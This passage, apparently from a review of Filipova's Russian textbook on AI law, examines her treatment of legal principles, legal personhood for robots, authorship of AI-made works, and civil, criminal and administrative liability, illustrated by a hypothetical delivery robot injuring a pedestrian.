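| United States | Order 14110 is in force, but repeal is likely | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| China | Rules on labelling AI content and on facial recognition are drafts | Final versions of both took effect in 2025 |
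| United Kingdom | A bill easing the rules on automated decisions is before Parliament | It became law in June 2025 |
| United Nations | An advisory body proposes an international scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 |

### Which principles, and which branch of law?

Two of Begishev and Tomashevski's criticisms are about theory. One concerns which principles should balance innovation against citizens' rights. The other concerns whether AI rules belong to a single branch of law, such as information law or the newer idea of digital law, or are spread across many branches.

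The third lecture has a section on principles, so the objection about them is only partly fair. Drawing on other legal scholars, Filipova lists four principles: the priority of human rights and of the safety of society and the state; openness about how people develop and use AI; equal access without discrimination; and the right to choose how to deal with AI, including the right to refuse it. She places respect for human dignity above all four.

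She then adds ten principles from the government's 2020 concept, the first of which is encouraging the technology, but does not explain how the two lists fit together. If a clinic wanted to replace its receptionists with a chatbot and a patient insisted on a person, the right to refuse would support the patient, while a policy of encouraging AI would support the clinic. Putting dignity first suggests that the patient should win, but Filipova never works through such a conflict.

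She comes closest with transparency. She writes that since nobody can make a complex system fully transparent, the ethical principle becomes a narrower legal one, under which developers should be able to explain how the system reaches its results and users should have access to information about its algorithms. She would also like access to the program's code on some key points, but notes that intellectual property and trade secrets may prevent it. She does not say which interest should prevail.

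The reviewers' criticism is better founded on the legal system. Filipova mentions that some scholars want a separate "robot law", but does not say whether she agrees. She implies that AI rules are spread across all branches of law by covering the branches one by one in the last two lectures. She comes closest to an explicit answer in the sixth lecture's passage on constitutional law, where she argues that Russia is preparing separate laws for transport, medicine and education, and that these will be consistent only if the constitution sets out common principles. The rules would then stay in their existing branches but share constitutional principles. This is a reasonable answer to the reviewers, but a student could easily miss it, and it belongs in the third lecture.

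## Can AI be a legal person, and who pays for the harm it causes?

In 2020, Filipova treated a robot as property whose owner is liable for what it does, according to the DSTU file. An injured person can claim against the owner or, if the robot was defective, the manufacturer. She compared this with other cases in which one person pays for harm caused by another, such as employers for their workers and parents for their children.

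Developers disliked this position because such claims discourage investors. It also becomes harder to defend as machines learn, since a robot may do something neither its owner nor its maker could have foreseen. Filipova says lawyers first asked whether AI could have legal personality (the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name) because they needed someone to hold liable.

### Registered robots and electronic persons

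In 2016 Dmitry Grishin, who chaired the board of the internet company Mail.Ru Group and had founded a robotics investment fund, proposed a Russian law on robots. It would have added a chapter on "robot agents" to the Civil Code. An owner could choose to enter a complex robot in a state register, and creditors could then claim only against the robot's own property. The law would treat an unregistered robot's actions as its owner's. Grishin wanted to attract investment by limiting what owners and creators could lose.

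Anton Ivanov, who headed Russia's Supreme Arbitration Court until its abolition in 2014, criticised the concept. He argued first that such an agent would be a subject of civil law with every feature of a company except an organisation. The law assumes that its subjects have enough consciousness and will to take part in commerce, but the robots of the time could not do so without constant human help, so their legal personality would be a fiction.

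Under the concept, every robot would also remain somebody's property, making it both a subject and an object of law. Ivanov asked what right such a robot would have to its own money. It might own the money outright, even though the robot itself had an owner, or it might have only a limited right, and the law would then have to specify who held the remaining rights.

Finally, Ivanov argued that the concept could leave victims without compensation. It distinguished a robot's owner from its holder, meaning whoever is using it, so one robot could be the holder of another. Since the holder's liability was also limited, an injured person might find that the holder was just another robot with no money. Ivanov concluded that the concept in effect limited the owner's liability. He preferred to treat robots as a special kind of property and leave the owner fully liable.

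The weakest argument against legal personhood for AI is that it lacks consciousness, because companies have no minds either. Filipova notes, however, that a company's actions can always be traced to people, while an AI system's may not be. The argument that victims could go unpaid is much stronger. Compulsory insurance for each registered robot would solve that problem, but the insurance would be what protects the victim, and the robot's legal status would add little.

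Some of the lawyers who had worked on Grishin's concept wrote a Model Convention on Robotics and AI in 2017. It was a private draft from a research centre called Robopravo, not a treaty. It would require robots to carry a black box, like an aircraft's, that records everything they do, and any robot in physical contact with people to have an emergency stop button. Developers would have to presume that AI is dangerous. The draft left open whether robots might become subjects of law. For an injured person, the black box may be the most useful of these ideas, since it would show what the robot did before the accident.

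In the DSTU file, Filipova says the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics proposed recognising complex robots that make their own decisions as electronic persons. This overstates the resolution, which asked the European Commission to consider such a status in the long run, alongside compulsory insurance and compensation funds. A study for Parliament's legal affairs committee had opposed the idea because it would put humans and machines on the same level. In October 2020 Parliament decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. Filipova is more careful in the third edition, where she mentions only that Parliament discussed the question.

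### Filipova's own view

The third edition sets out four ways in which civil law could treat an AI system:

- as a source of increased danger, the Russian category that includes cars;
- as a special kind of property, similar to an animal, which also acts on its own;
- as an electronic person, with a status modelled on a company's;
- as an electronic agent, with limited capacity to take part in civil-law dealings such as online trade.

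Under the first two, the system remains an object. Filipova notes that the comparison with animals is imperfect, because lawmakers wrote the rules on animals mainly for pets, which should not normally hurt anyone. She calls the electronic agent a compromise, since the system would have some rights and duties without being a full subject of law.

Filipova reports conflicting views on legal personality for AI. Horst Eidenmüller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, would let the next generation of robots own property and make contracts. D. M. Mocanu, a researcher at the University of Leuven, proposes "gradient" personality, a set of rights and duties above a minimum threshold that would apply only for certain purposes. Others reject personality because a machine has no will. Filipova adds that some large corporations favour it because they want to avoid liability for the robots they use.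 Ivanov suspected the same motive behind Grishin's concept.

In the DSTU file, Filipova also reports the moral argument that denying sociable robots the status of moral subjects would resemble discrimination against a group of people. The prevailing answer is that current systems have too little in common with humans to be owed that status.

Filipova's own position is hard to find among these. Citing her 2023 article with Koroteev, she writes in the third edition that lawyers mostly see no point in making AI a full subject of law, but also doubt whether its present status as an object can last. She herself says that treating AI as an object severely limits the possible answers on liability and authorship. In 2020 she went further, writing that if civil law accepted AI as a subject, labour law would eventually do the same. She seems to accept that AI is an object for now and to expect pressure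 for change, but she never says at what point the law should change.

She writes that recognising an AI system as a legal person would require the constitution to set out its basic duties, including obedience to Asimov's laws, and its rights, such as protection of its body and code, access to energy and the right to make digital copies of itself. Some lawyers would also limit how long an AI system could exist or confine it to one body. Their opponents reply that a fixed lifespan implies a right to destroy the system. A French bill of 2020 would have avoided these questions by denying AI systems legal personality and placing the resulting obligations on their users, but it never became law.

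### Authorship and work

Authorship raises the same problem, even when no one is harmed. Article 1228 of the Russian Civil Code defines an author as the person whose creative work produced a result. Filipova asks about works that AI makes alone, setting aside those that people make with AI as a tool.

She finds a flaw in each solution. If nobody is the author, the work enters the public domain and companies have less reason to invest. She considers it illogical to name the developer as author, because the developer did not conceive the work. Joint authorship by developer and user has the same flaw, and the user has an interest in denying that the program contributed. Making the AI system the author requires giving it legal personality. She suggests that the proposal to treat AI like an employee who creates works for an employer requires this too, since the system would still be the author.

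One proposal avoids most of these difficulties by giving the system's owner, or whoever rents it, the exclusive right to use the work it produces, with nobody as the author. This would give companies a reason to invest without making the system a legal person. Filipova lists it as a possible solution but does not choose it.

She then writes that courts are already deciding the question in practice. Her example is a dispute over a financial report produced by Dreamwriter, a system built by the Chinese company Tencent. Another company copied the report and argued that it was in the public domain, but a court in Shenzhen held that copyright protected it. The case does not settle her question, however, because the court protected Tencent's rights, not Dreamwriter's, and relied on the choices that Tencent's staff had made about data and templates. It was therefore a case of people using a tool,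 a kind of case she had set aside.

The DSTU file's discussion of labour law deals more with protecting workers than with the status of robots. Filipova suggests that the law could reserve some kinds of work for humans, set quotas for jobs held by people, and regulate work that people and robots do side by side. The dangers include robots that behave unpredictably after learning and the stress of working at a machine's pace. She also warns that employers can use AI to profile each worker and predict their behaviour, which shifts power towards the employer. Russian labour law set no limits on this in 2020.

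### A delivery robot injures a passer-by

In the third edition, Filipova lists five options for liability when an AI system causes damage. The owner could be liable in every case. An insurance fund that owners pay into could compensate the victim. The law could treat an autonomous robot's actions as force majeure, an extraordinary event that no one could prevent, in which case nobody would pay. Liability could also depend on the cause, so that the manufacturer pays for a design defect, the developer pays for a software failure and, if the system is self-learning, whoever contributed most to its training pays. Finally, the system itself could be liable.

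The DSTU file adds a rule from the legalist approach that the person who launched the robot is liable. Supporters of the technological approach preferred a fund that would take a percentage of the economic gains from robots.

Suppose a pizza company buys a delivery robot, an employee sends it out with an order, and the robot knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. The table shows what each rule would mean in this case.

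| Who is liable | Who pays the pedestrian | Does Russian law allow this now? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The pizza company | Yes, if the company was also in control of the robot |
| Manufacturer | The company that built the robot | Yes, for a defect, but it can escape by proving that it was not at fault |
| Person who launched it | The employee | Not directly: the employer pays for harm done in the course of work |
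| Insurance fund | The fund, from owners' contributions | There is no general fund for robots, though a company may buy insurance |
| The robot | The robot, from whatever property it has | No, because it cannot own anything |
| Nobody | The pedestrian bears the cost | Hardly, because a robot's own malfunction is not force majeure |

The pedestrian would normally sue the pizza company. Under Article 1079 of the Civil Code, whoever lawfully holds a source of increased danger must pay for the harm it causes even without fault, unless force majeure or the victim's own intent caused the harm. If the pizza company had rented the robot, it would usually pay in place of the owner. Filipova explains that courts decide case by case what counts as a source of increased danger, and a small machine moving at walking pace is borderline. If the court decided that the robot did not count, Article 1064 would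 apply, and the company could avoid paying by proving that it was not at fault.

Article 1095 makes manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault, even if the victim did not buy the product, but it covers only goods bought for consumer use. If the robot was bought for a business, the general rule on fault applies instead, which weakens the claim against the manufacturer. Under a 2024 amendment to Law 258-FZ, a company that tests AI in an experimental legal regime must insure against harm to others, so the insurer would pay if the robot were part of such a test.

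Grishin's concept would have left the pedestrian worse off. If the company had registered the robot, the pedestrian could have claimed only against the robot's own property. Registration was voluntary, so owners would have had the most reason to register their riskiest robots.

Filipova reports that most lawyers prefer to hold the owner liable, but that the insurance fund is gaining support. As a robot gets better at making decisions, its owner has less reason to intervene and is less like someone using an ordinary tool. A fund suits this situation because the victim does not have to find out whose mistake it was. The rule about training would be much harder to apply, because the manufacturer may have trained the robot before sale and the robot may have learned more on the pizza company's routes. A pedestrian could hardly prove which contributed more.

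### Crimes and administrative offences

A fund does not settle whom to punish under criminal law. Filipova distinguishes four situations in both versions of the course. If a robot killed a pedestrian, a programmer might have made an error, a hacker might have taken control, or criminals might have built the machine to kill. In these three situations, a human is the offender. In the fourth, a self-learning robot chose the harmful action itself, and Filipova leaves open who should answer for it.

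The DSTU file gives a partial answer that is missing from the third edition's section on criminal law. In the file, Filipova cites Russian scholars who would look at the duties of each person involved with the system. If prosecutors cannot prove that someone neglected a duty, that person is not criminally liable. This protects a careful engineer, but it can also mean that no one is criminally liable for a death.

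In the third edition, she reports several ways to close that gap. One is to blame people for deploying a system they neither understand nor control. Another is to convict the robot. Supporters of this idea say it would express society's condemnation and ease the victims' distress, without excusing the manufacturer or owner. N. A. Lopashenko, a Russian criminal lawyer, expects that a "quasi-criminal" code may be needed, with measures to block or destroy dangerous AI. Filipova herself concludes that, for now, AI can only be the tool or means of a crime.

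Her section on administrative law also treats AI as a tool and places liability on the creator or user who influenced the outcome. One proposal would make a designated person automatically liable unless they could show someone else was to blame. Another would add driverless vehicles to the traffic chapter of the Code of Administrative Offences but rule out liability without fault. The two proposals conflict on liability without fault, and Filipova does not say which she prefers.

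The third edition extends the public law lecture from four sections to ten, adding sections on information, environmental, medical and military law and two on court procedure. Several of the new sections discuss responsibility. Patients should be able to claim compensation after a failed experiment, and doctors should be able to insure against their errors. Filipova reports that Chinese judges must consult an AI system on every case and, if they reject its advice, explain why in writing. A rule that keeps the judge responsible may mean less in practice if disagreeing with the system takes extra work. China has also tested a program that can bring charges for eight kinds of crime without a human.

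### Is the book unclear about liability?

Begishev and Tomashevski write that the textbook leaves unclear which rules should determine liability for "smart" robots, especially when they cause harm. This criticism is too harsh as far as current law is concerned, because Filipova says plainly that AI is property, that it cannot commit a crime and that people are responsible for it.

The objection is fair about which people are liable and on what terms. A student could learn all five of Filipova's options and still not know whom the pedestrian should sue. She presents the options as alternatives, although Russian law already combines claims against owners and manufacturers, and she does not say which are law and which are proposals. Her civil law section cites the Civil Code's articles on computer programs and authorship but none of its articles on compensation for harm.

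The reviewers add that Filipova discussed liability in two 2024 articles, one on AI, robots and neurotechnologies and the other on intelligent robots, cyborgs and genetically enhanced people. The textbook does not refer students to either article on liability. Its civil law section cites neither, and the public law lecture cites the second only on the protection of the brain and the blurring line between humans and machines. A teacher could fill most of this gap by assigning Articles 1064, 1079 and 1095 of the Civil Code with the seventh lecture and asking the class to apply them to a case like that of the delivery robot.
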